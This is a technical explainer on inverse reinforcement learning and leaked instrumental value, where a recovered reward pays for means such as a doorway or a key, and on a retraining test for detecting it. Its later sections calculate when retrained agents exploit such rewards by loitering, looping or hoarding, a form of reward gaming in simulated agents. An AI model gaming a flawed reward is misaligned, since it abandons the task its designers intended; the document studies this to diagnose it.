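# Retraining on learned rewards in new environments as a test for leaked instrumental value

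## What is leaked instrumental value, and how does the retraining test look for it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from a record of what an expert (a person or another program) did. The reward function gives each situation a number, high for what the expert was after and low for everything else. Engineers can then train a new agent to collect as much of that reward as possible. But the inferred function may also reward things the expert used only as means, such as a doorway or a key. This error is called leaked instrumental value. The retraining test is one way to look for it. An experimenter keeps the inferred reward fixed, changes the environment, trains a new agent from scratch, and watches whether it lingers in the doorway instead of going where the expert was going.

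### Reward and value

IRL research mostly uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a task that unfolds step by step. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, dynamics T, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each action or each move. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The definition in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes where the agent starts, which matters for the retraining test because an experimenter can change it.

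In a simple example, a walker starts in the west room of a two-room house. A chair stands in the east room, and the only connection between the rooms is a doorway. The states are the floor tiles, and the actions are stepping north, south, east or west, or standing still. Under the dynamics, a step into a wall leaves the walker where it was. Reaching the chair gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other tile gives a reward of 0.

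A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible, and V* is the value under such a policy. If γ is 0.9 and the doorway is three steps from the chair, the doorway's value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The walker's starting tile, ten steps from the chair, has a value of about 0.35, and a far corner, thirteen steps from the chair, has a value of about 0.25. All three tiles have a reward of 0.

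So the doorway has value but no reward. Its value is instrumental, which means it comes only from leading to later reward, and it depends on the floor plan in a way that reward does not. If the chair is moved into the west room, the doorway's value will depend on its new distance from the chair, but its reward will still be 0.

In a variant of the house, the door is locked and the key is on the floor of the west room. The state must now include both the walker's position and whether it holds the key. Picking up the key gives no reward, but it raises the value of the walker's state because fewer steps remain to the chair. A second key to the same lock would not raise the value further.

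### What leaks

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer repeatedly sees the walker cross the west room, go through the doorway and stop at the chair, and has to work out what the walker is being rewarded for. The true reward is the function the walker is pursuing, and the recovered reward is the function the inference method outputs. The two may differ. Ng and Russell named degeneracy as a key issue in every version of the problem, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since every policy then receives the same total reward.

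A more plausible reward in the set gives 1 for the chair and a small amount for standing in the doorway. If the doorway reward is too small to make stopping there worthwhile, the best policy in the original house is still to walk straight to the chair, so the walks look the same with or without the doorway reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a household example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice alone does not show which. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she would prefer ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

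They also offer an exact definition. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the recovered one. Then r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*, with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

The numbers c and k are included because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, does not change which policies are best when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run, as it does in the paper's setting. The recovered reward contains almost no leaked instrumental value when β is close to 0. When β equals 1, it is the value function, so every tile in the house gives more reward the nearer it is to the chair.

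Marklund and colleagues concede that this definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be a neat blend of the two functions. A test works better with a looser definition, under which a leak is any part of a recovered reward that directly rewards instrumental value, however unevenly across states. For example, a recovered reward that is too high at the doorway but correct on every other tile would still contain a leak. Different mechanisms can produce leaks, some in the inference method and some in the expert's own choices.

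Two kinds of behaviour would reveal a leak: loitering and hoarding. An agent loiters if it stays at a rewarded means, such as a doorway, or keeps returning to it, instead of going on to the end that the means served. An agent hoards if it collects more of a useful item than the task can use, such as many keys to a single lock.

### Why infer a reward at all

Copying the walker would be simpler than learning a reward. Behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation, fits a direct mapping from states to the expert's actions. The copied policy may work perfectly well in the original house. But if a builder bricks up the doorway and opens another at the far end of the wall, the policy will walk the agent into the bricked-up doorway. A reward for reaching the chair is still correct in the altered house, and an agent trained on it there can find the new route.

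This is the main argument for IRL and goes back to the start of the field. Arora and Doshi attribute to Stuart Russell's 1998 work the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment, such as a noisier response to the agent's actions, is likely to make the old policy unusable. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeats the claim and describes it as the presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests. Its example is motorway driving, where retracing an expert's path is useless because the traffic is different every time.

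The aim has changed little since. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drivers who demonstrate driving on a closed test track for a system that will have to drive on city streets. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) contrast a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it was learned in, with a reward that can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics.

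Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm finds a policy that scores about as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward, but they noted that it need not recover that reward. Their guarantee relies on the policy encountering each relevant feature of the environment about as often as the expert does, with later encounters discounted, and a policy trained on a wrong reward can also do this. Good performance in the expert's environment is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is right. Gleave and Toyer distinguish differences between candidate rewards that never change the best policy, such as a change of scale, from those that do. An engineer can ignore the first kind. Many differences are of the second kind, though they may change the best policy only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

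Leaked instrumental value threatens the intended advantage of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) over imitation, which is that a learned reward should still work in a new environment. Suppose reaching a doorway was useful in one house because of where the walls stood. A learned reward function that rewards the agent for reaching the doorway will still do so in a house with a different layout, even if going there no longer helps.

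### The steps of the test

The retraining test directly checks whether a learned reward transfers to new environments. Its steps come from ordinary transfer experiments, and the full procedure is as follows.

1. Infer. Record the expert in the original environment and run an IRL method on the record to get a recovered reward.
2. Freeze. Allow no further updates to that reward, whatever the new agent does.
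3. Change one thing: the layout, the dynamics or the start state. The experimenter might move the doorway, make the floor slippery, or start the walker in the east room, where it has no use for the doorway at all. Changing several things together makes a failure harder to trace.
4. Discard the old agent, including any policy that the IRL method trained along the way.
5. Train a fresh agent, from a random starting point, on the frozen reward in the changed environment.
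6. Score the fresh agent by the true reward, which it has never received.
7. Record where it spends its time: how many steps in the doorway, how many keys picked up, how often it reaches the chair.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran experiments of this kind in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they shifted the wall of a small maze so that an agent that had to go round it on the left during training had to go round it on the right afterwards. In another, they disabled and shrank two legs of the agent, a simulated four-legged "ant". Each time, they trained a new policy on the reward they had learned before the change.

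Scoring by the true reward may look roundabout when one could simply compare the two reward functions. Arora and Doshi explain why that comparison fails. Two rewards that differ everywhere by scale and a constant can produce identical behaviour, while two that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies choose differently is no better, since a single wrong choice, at the doorway for instance, can ruin the whole task. They conclude that one should compare what the policies earn under the true reward. Villin and colleagues write this loss for a changed environment P, which in their notation covers both the start state and the dynamics:

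loss(r̂, P) = V*_P(r) − V_P^π̂(r).

The first term is the most that any agent could earn in P under the true reward r. The second is what an agent earns under r when it follows π̂, the best policy for the recovered reward r̂ in P. A loss of zero means that an agent trained to optimize r̂ in P earns as much true reward as possible there. Villin and colleagues' version also credits the agent for keeping its actions varied. They take the largest loss over a set of environments, so a large loss in one house is enough to count against a reward.

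The formula assumes a perfectly trained agent, but actual training falls short. For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained another agent on the true reward in the same changed environment. If even that agent does badly, the task is hard or the training is poor, and a low score for the agent trained on the recovered reward is only weak evidence of a flaw in that reward.

To score this way, the experimenter must know the true reward, which nobody does when the expert is a person. Researchers therefore use a trained program as the expert. Fu and colleagues trained one on a reward they had chosen, recorded its behaviour, and hid the reward from the IRL method.

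The last step is easy to leave out, but a search for leaks depends on it because a total score doesn't show how the agent failed. For example, a walker that bumps along a wall and one that stands in the doorway until time runs out both earn 0, but only the second looks like the product of a leak.

### Relearning and policy transfer

Researchers run two neighbouring procedures that are easy to confuse with the retraining test, and a failure in either has a different meaning.

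Relearning tests a learned reward without changing the environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a learned reward, trained a randomly initialised agent on it in the original environment, and scored that agent by the true reward. Their rewards came from comparisons between pairs of short behaviour clips, not from expert demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to any method that trains an agent and a reward together. The reward only has to guide that one agent from its current behaviour, and most of the data come from places the agent visits. The agent can therefore end up behaving well while the finished reward is useless for training a new agent from scratch. McKinney and colleagues saw this in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Giving the first agent more training between rounds of data collection improved its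 own score but worsened the scores of fresh agents trained on the finished reward.

The length of training can also affect the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new agents on rewards that its method had corrected with human feedback. The agents reached near-optimal performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management, but in glucose monitoring their performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the repair process had used.

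Relearning can also miss a leak. In the two-room house, a small reward for the doorway still leaves walking to the chair optimal, so a fresh agent trained in that same house passes the test. But if the path from the doorway to the chair is long enough, collecting the same doorway reward at every step outweighs the reward for reaching the chair.

Policy transfer runs the old agent in a changed environment without further training. For comparison, Fu and colleagues took a policy that an imitation method had learned in the original maze and ran it this way in the altered one. When such an agent fails, the failure reflects what it learned to do in the old maze. It may be unrelated to any recovered reward, since a purely imitative agent need not have one.

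| Procedure | Environment | Agent | What is on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | original | fresh, trained on the frozen reward | whether the reward can teach the task again |
| Policy transfer | changed | old, with no further training | whether the old behaviour still works |
| Retraining test | changed | fresh, trained on the frozen reward | whether the reward still describes the task |

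The retraining test is the only one of these that directly checks whether learned rewards transfer, but it wasn't designed to detect leaks, and its score doesn't distinguish them from other causes of failure. Suppose the newly trained walker never reaches the chair. The recovered reward may favor standing in the doorway, which would be a leak. But the reward may instead be wrong about a corner the expert never entered, or it may be correct and the agent may not have trained for long enough. A retrained agent's failure is therefore not enough to show a leak.

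## How does a recovered reward come to pay for a doorway or a key?

An IRL method infers a reward from the expert's behaviour alone, and instrumental value influences that behaviour at every step. The walker heads for the doorway because it leads to the chair. A method can explain those steps by rewarding the chair and assuming that the walker planned ahead, or by rewarding the doorway itself. The steps alone often fit both explanations, and several features of the methods make them more likely to reward the doorway.

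### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers found part of the problem while working on reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. Carelessly chosen extra rewards change what the agent learns. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and earned the bonus on every lap. Klassen (2016) retells the case in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of that name, in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add rewards safely.

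Their solution, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state that the move leads to. The agent gains extra reward when it enters a state with high potential and loses reward when it leaves. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero, so the agent gains no extra reward by going in circles.

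The proof that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged is short. Arriving at a tile s′ earns γΦ(s′). Leaving it one step later costs Φ(s′), which the extra step of discounting shrinks to γΦ(s′), so the payment and the charge cancel. Over a whole walk everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the charge for leaving the starting tile, and the agent can do nothing about that. (The potential has to be bounded, and zero wherever an episode ends.)

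Klassen gives the proof in a form that helps in understanding IRL. Let Q*(s, a) be the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging shows that Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

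Suppose the doorway in the two-room house has a potential of 1, every other tile has 0, and γ is 0.9. Shaping then adds 0.9 to the reward for stepping into the doorway, −1 for stepping out, and −0.1 for each step spent standing there. If an agent enters and never leaves, the penalties for staying have a discounted sum of 0.9, which cancels the gain from entering. So the shaped reward gives the agent no reason to loiter, even though it depends on the doorway. But someone watching the agent couldn't tell the shaped reward from the true one, however long they watched.

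A perfect expert leaves even more open. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend earlier work by Metelli and colleagues to write down every reward under which a given expert's actions are optimal:

r̂(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

V can be any function of the state. The penalty ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for other actions. An expert who never makes a mistake gives no information about how bad mistakes would be.

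An expert that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward, because it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. IRL researchers commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, under which the expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where β here sets how reliably it picks the better action. The related maximum causal entropy model assumes an expert that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use an earlier proof that either kind of behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible next states of the same action while keeping the average the same, and also allows any reward for impossible moves, such as walking through a wall. Observing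 random mistakes therefore shrinks the set of candidate rewards considerably, but the set still includes the shaped doorway reward.

### What an adversarial method learns

A method has to return one reward from this set, and its design affects which one. Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two models against each other. One is a policy π that learns to imitate the expert. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a given state and action came from the expert and not from π. In the simplest version the discriminator has the form

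D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where f is a learned function that will become the recovered reward. Training alternates between the two. The policy acts for a while, the discriminator practises telling its actions from the expert's, and the policy then improves itself on the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D reduces that reward to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The policy is therefore maximising f, plus a bonus for varied actions, since −log π is large for actions it rarely takes.

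If training succeeds, the policy ends up acting just as the expert does. The discriminator then can do no better than guess, so D = ½ for every state and action. That requires exp f(s, a) to equal the expert's own probability of taking the action, π_E(a|s), and hence

f*(s, a) = log π_E(a|s).

So far this only restates what the expert does. The assumption of maximum causal entropy connects it to value. Under that assumption, π_E(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a) − V*(s)), where Q* and V* both include the bonus for varied actions. Taking logarithms gives f* = Q* − V*, which is the advantage A*. If we ignore the bonus, the advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

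In the house, such a reward contains advantages that come from the floor plan. In the doorway, three steps from the chair, stepping towards the chair has an advantage of 0. Standing still has an advantage of about −0.07, because it delays reaching the chair by one step, and stepping back west has an advantage of about −0.14. The true reward for all three actions is 0.

In a house with no randomness, the advantage is also r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward shaped with V* as the potential. Klassen points out that this choice of potential makes the optimal value of every state zero, and that learning then becomes easy. An agent doesn't need to plan, because the action with the highest immediate reward is always the right one. The planning is already built into the reward, but it was done for the old house. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled with its environment,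 and in several of their experiments it led new agents to copy the expert's old moves after the environment had changed.

Some engineers deliberately reward the means to a goal because this makes the task easier to learn. In long robotic tasks, the true reward is often a single signal of success at the end, which is hard to learn from. *HIRL* (2016) instead infers a sequence of sub-goals from demonstrations and builds a reward for reaching each one.

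A discriminator can learn a shaped reward even when it doesn't see the next state. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) explain that a network given only the state and the action can learn to predict the next state and reward the predicted change in potential. Their method compresses the state and the action into a code that carries as little information as possible about the next state, and trains the discriminator on that code.

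Fu and colleagues chose instead to give the shaping a place of its own. In the full version of AIRL,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The functions g and h are both learned. The term γh(s′) − h(s) has the form of potential shaping, and h is meant to absorb the value. When training ends, the experimenter keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h.

The argument that value will go into h runs as follows. Suppose that moves have certain outcomes and that the true reward depends on the state alone. Then f must still end up equal to the advantage, so

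g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

for every possible move. Only h can vary with s′ on the left, so h has to match V* up to a constant. The terms −h(s) and −V*(s) then agree as well, again up to a constant, and what is left is g(s) = r(s) plus a constant. The chair pays 1 more than any other tile, and the doorway pays no more than a corner.

This works only if chains of links connect all the states in the environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The house meets this condition because the walker can always stand still, so from any tile it can reach both that tile and the next one in one step.

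The protection disappears if g may depend on the action as well as the state, because g = A* with h = 0 everywhere then fits just as well as the intended answer. Fu and colleagues saw this in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered that reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action.

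The separation is also less reliable in practice than in the proof, because the discriminator scores only the sum of the terms. Where h approximates V* poorly, training will push g to make up the difference on the moves used in training. And if the recorded moves from a tile nearly always lead to the same next tile, g can in effect predict s′ from s and absorb some of the value.

### Choices that already include the future

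In potential shaping, the penalty for leaving the doorway offsets the reward for entering it. Marklund and colleagues describe a mechanism that produces a reward for standing in the doorway, with no penalty to offset it. Their result is about preference data, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, not about demonstrations.

They model a person who judges a clip partly by where it ends. For a clip that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the person's score is

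r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V*(s_T).

The person scores a clip by adding the rewards along the way to the value of the final state, meaning all the reward they expect to follow from it. The probability that they choose one clip over another is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first clip's score minus the second's. The usual learning method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the same σ but assumes that the person adds up only the rewards of the states shown in the clip.

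Suppose every comparison is between two one-step clips that begin in the same state, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The reward of the shared starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends on V*(s₁) − V*(s₁′), while the method models it as depending on r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). With unlimited data, the method will reproduce the person's choice probabilities exactly, which requires the two differences to be equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others, r̂ must equal V* plus a constant. This is their Theorem 2, and it is the extreme case of conflation as they define it, with β = 1.

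The house example shows roughly how large the effect is, if its discounted values stand in for the long-run averages that Marklund and colleagues use. Both clips start one tile west of the doorway. In one, the walker steps into the doorway, which has a value of 0.73, and in the other it steps back to a tile with a value of 0.59. The simulated person picks the doorway clip about 53 times in 100. Fitting a reward to that slight preference gives the doorway about 0.14 more reward than the other tile, though the true reward is zero at both.

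Longer clips reduce the problem but don't remove it. Both calculations count the rewards within the clip correctly, and value enters only through the last state, so the method recovers some mixture of reward and value. How much this matters depends on how people judge clips. If they scored each clip only on what happened in it, value would not leak into the learned reward this way. Marklund and colleagues think it more plausible that value influences people's choices, and they cite experiments by Christiano and colleagues in which learned rewards did come to reflect value.

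A learned reward for hoarding keys also requires an error in generalising from the clips. V* does not rise when the walker picks up a second key to the same lock, so a method that recovered V* exactly would give no reward for it. But if the method models the reward as a fixed weight times the number of keys held, and no clip showed a walker with two, the second key will add as much reward as the first.

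Theorem 2 does not apply directly to demonstrations, because its method ignores the future. IRL methods model the expert as planning ahead, but they have to assume how far ahead.

### Assuming the wrong horizon

The discount factor γ sets that distance. An expert with a small γ cares mostly about rewards that come soon, while one with γ near 1 will work for distant ones. People differ in this, and the same person may differ between tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives the example of a mobile health application whose users choose between goals for less than a year, one to two years, or longer. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

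Suppose the expert plans with γ and the method assumes a smaller number, γ̂. One reward that always explains the behaviour perfectly is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + (γ − γ̂)·V*(s′).

We can check this by adding γ̂V*(s′), the future value that the method's assumed short-sighted expert would expect after the move. The total, r + γV*(s′), is the move's value to the real expert, so both experts make the same choices. The reward has to include the part of the future value that the assumed expert ignores. If γ is 0.9 and γ̂ is 0.5, the reward for each step into the doorway is 0.4 × 0.73, or about 0.29. If γ̂ is 0, the reward for each move includes the full discounted value of what follows, much as in Theorem 2.

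The true reward may also fit, in which case the method need not choose this one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a wrong discount factor does no harm when only one transition is rewarded, because discounting then doesn't affect which policy is best. In the house with one chair, for example, a perfect walker takes the shortest route to the chair whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5.

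That changes if a stool worth 0.3 stands two steps from the walker's starting tile, in the direction away from the doorway, and sitting on it ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the stool is worth 0.24 at the start and the chair, ten steps away, is worth 0.35, so the walker goes to the chair. A method that assumes γ̂ = 0.5 values the stool at 0.075 and the chair at only 0.001, so under the true reward it predicts that the walker will take the stool. To explain the walk by raising the chair's reward alone, the method would have to make the chair worth about 77. It could instead place a reward of just under 10 in the doorway, or rewards of less than 0.1 on the tiles along the route, rising slightly from each tile to the next. It could also give the stool a negative reward. But if the stool's reward is known and the method limits how large rewards can be, as many do, it has to put the reward near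 the steps that need explaining.

A method can return a reward far from the true one even when its discount factor is nearly correct. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in 2022, while leaving the question open, but proved this two years later for every standard model of the expert. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They showed that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are close to unrelated.

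Potential shaping can lead a method to put reward directly on a doorway or a key. A method that assumes a discount factor of γ̂ cannot detect an added term γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), for any potential function Φ. If the agent actually discounts by γ, that term equals harmless shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), minus (γ − γ̂)Φ(s′). The second part is a direct reward or penalty for arriving in s′, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, it can be large even when γ and γ̂ are almost equal. This is a worst case, since a method that favors small or simple rewards will usually avoid very large potentials. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the result.

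Xu and colleagues found that assuming too short a horizon often gives better results, which seems to point the other way. They ran two standard IRL methods on four kinds of grid task, with experts whose true discount factor was 0.99, and tried 20 smaller values for each. They counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. In all four tasks, and with every amount of data, the best discount factor was below 0.99. When data were scarce, the errors typically fell at first as the assumed horizon grew, then rose sharply.

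They explain the pattern with a bound on how much true reward the learned policy loses. One part of the bound is the loss from planning with too short a horizon,

(γ₀ − γ̂)·R_max / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)),

where γ₀ is the true discount factor and R_max the largest possible reward. It shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The other part is the error from estimating the reward with limited data, and it grows with γ̂. Xu and colleagues attribute some of that growth to overfitting, arguing that a longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward and so gives the method more ways to fit noise. This last argument is doubtful where rewards may depend on actions, since a method with no foresight at all can make any policy optimal by rewarding its actions one by one. The experimental pattern does not depend on it.

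The two findings are compatible because the studies judged rewards by different standards. Xu and colleagues tested each reward in the environment it came from, and planned with the same shortened horizon that had produced it. Under those conditions the reward r + (γ − γ̂)V*(s′) would score perfectly, even though it also rewards reaching the doorway. Skalse and Abate asked whether the reward ranks policies as the true one does, and by that standard it can fail badly. A shorter horizon can therefore help a method copy the expert from few examples while putting more information about the old floor plan into the reward. Xu and colleagues did not test for that, since they never froze a reward and retrained on it in a changed environment.

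### Rewards that predict almost every action

Even with the right horizon, a method may select the wrong reward because that reward predicts behavior nearly as well as the right one. For example, a person might spend 99 days on dull work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal and a perfect account of how the work serves it predicts all 100. But a model with the right goal can be wrong about how the work serves it. If that error leads it to predict a day off on two of the days when the person worked, it gets only 98 days right, and a method that selects for accuracy will choose the model in which the person enjoys dull work.

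Scoring by probability instead of counting hits helps only a little. If the enjoyment model gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day, its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, is about −5.6. Most of that comes from day 100, when the person did something else. A model with the right goal that gives each day's actual activity a probability of 0.94 scores about −6.2, which is worse, because it gave slightly lower probabilities to what happened on the other 99 days.

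Potential shaping produces exact ties between rewards, which more of the same data cannot break. Here the right reward would win if everything else in the model were correct, but by so little that an unrelated error can reverse the result. The margin also narrows as the plan gets longer. In the two-room house, a reward for reaching the doorway explains only seven of the walker's ten steps, because a walker with that reward would stop there. If the west room were a corridor 297 steps long, the same reward would explain 297 steps out of 300.

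One can object that the way people do dull work usually reflects its purpose. A student who enjoyed reading for its own sake would not read the chapters on the syllabus, in order, and stop after the exam. A model that includes the goal can predict such details, and with many of them it may clearly outperform a model that assumes enjoyment. But the data must record those details and extend to the end of the plan. Online services, for example, may record a student opening course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Such data don't include day 100, so the enjoyment model predicts all of the recorded behavior correctly.

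## How small a leak makes a retrained agent loiter or hoard?

A recovered reward can contain a leak and still train an agent that behaves well. The agent loiters or hoards only if it can earn more reward from the means than it loses by delaying the goal. In a simple enough task, we can calculate exactly how large the leak must be for this to happen.

### Waiting in the doorway

Suppose the house is a single corridor, with a doorway one step before the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of R and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The recovered reward is correct except that it adds b for each step the walker spends in the doorway. In the original corridor, a moving floor carries the walker from the doorway to the goal, so it can't wait there or turn back, and every walk to the goal collects b exactly once. A perfect expert goes straight through whether b is zero or a thousand times R, so its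 walks put no upper limit on b.

The experimenter now switches off the moving floor and trains a new agent on the frozen reward. An agent that waits in the doorway for ever collects b(1 + γ + γ² + …), or b/(1 − γ). An agent that leaves at once collects b for the step it has already spent there, and then γR for the goal. Waiting wins when

b/(1 − γ) > b + γR, which simplifies to b > (1 − γ)R.

That threshold is 0.1R when γ is 0.9 and 0.01R when γ is 0.99. If the goal is k steps beyond the doorway, the threshold falls to γ^(k−1)(1 − γ)R, because discounting shrinks the goal's reward. In the two-room house, where k = 3, the threshold is 0.081R when γ is 0.9.

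The agent has no reason to wait for a while and then leave. If it gains more than it loses by waiting one step, the same is true of the next step, because its position hasn't changed. The true reward it collects therefore drops from the full amount to nothing as b crosses the threshold, rather than declining gradually as b grows.

If the agent can turn back but not stand still, it can step out of the doorway and in again, collecting b on every other step. This wins when b exceeds (1 − γ²)R/γ, which is about 0.21R at γ = 0.9. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a special case in which the agent gets the same reward for every move the expert would have made and nothing for any other move. The agent can copy the expert until one move before the end, then alternate between a wrong move and a right one.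 The final move earns the same as any other right move, so b equals R and looping wins whenever γ is at least 0.618, and most agents train with a γ much closer to 1.

The γ in these thresholds is the new agent's discount factor, so the same frozen reward can pass or fail depending on the γ the experimenter chooses for retraining. A doorway reward of 0.05R doesn't make the agent loiter at γ = 0.9, but it does at γ = 0.99. With no discounting, any positive b makes the agent loiter.

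Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of positive circuits. They froze 19 reward models and trained new agents on each with different discount factors (γ). The models had been learned from human trainers, who pressed keys to reward or punish a simulated car as it learned to climb out of a valley. Performance fell as γ rose. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models produced the worst possible score, and at γ = 1 all of them did. The exact counts may not carry over to other learned rewards, because the original agents cared only about immediate reward, which probably encouraged the trainers to praise each good move.

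### Fetching spare keys

For hoarding, suppose the goal is two steps away and a spare key lies two steps off the path. Fetching the key and coming back delays the goal by four steps. The recovered reward gives b for picking up the key, once. Going straight to the goal earns γ²R, while the detour earns γ²b + γ⁶R. The detour wins when

b > (1 − γ⁴)R,

which is about 0.344R at γ = 0.9. This is more than three times the threshold for waiting in the doorway.

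Suppose the key lies in a heap of n keys and each extra key takes one more step to pick up. The threshold for going to the heap and emptying it is then (1 − γ)(1 − γ^(n+3))R/(1 − γⁿ), or about 0.115R with ten keys. As the heap grows, the threshold approaches 0.1R, which is also the threshold for standing in the doorway, because an endless heap would give the agent a key to collect at every step.

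| Behaviour | Threshold for b, γ = 0.9 | Threshold for b, γ = 0.99 | Share of true reward lost, γ = 0.9 | Share of true reward lost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the doorway | 0.100R | 0.010R | all | all |
| Stepping in and out of it | 0.211R | 0.020R | all | all |
| Fetching one spare key | 0.344R | 0.039R | 34% | 4% |
| Emptying a heap of ten keys | 0.115R | 0.013R | 75% | 12% |

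A reward that the agent can collect repeatedly is more dangerous than one that it uses up. At γ = 0.99, a reward of b collected at every step is worth 100b in total, while a single key is still worth only b. After taking the last key, the agent has no reason to stay, so it goes on to the goal and the only loss is from the delay. An agent rewarded for standing in a doorway can keep collecting the reward there, so it may never reach the goal.

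Hoarding can also lead to loitering. Suppose the recovered reward is w per step for each key the agent holds, instead of b for each key it picks up. An agent one step from the goal with n keys then receives nw for each step it waits. Waiting gives a higher return than finishing when w exceeds (1 − γ)R/n, so a second key halves the threshold.

### Shaping and the old floor plan

Potential shaping can't cause loitering. At a positive potential Φ, each step of waiting subtracts (1 − γ)Φ from the agent's reward. At a negative potential, each step adds reward, but waiting forever adds exactly as much in total as leaving at once, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. This holds in any new floor plan, provided the formula uses the state the agent actually reaches and the agent's own discount factor.

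Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct. But the agent keeps receiving a leaked doorway reward, however much it learns about the house.

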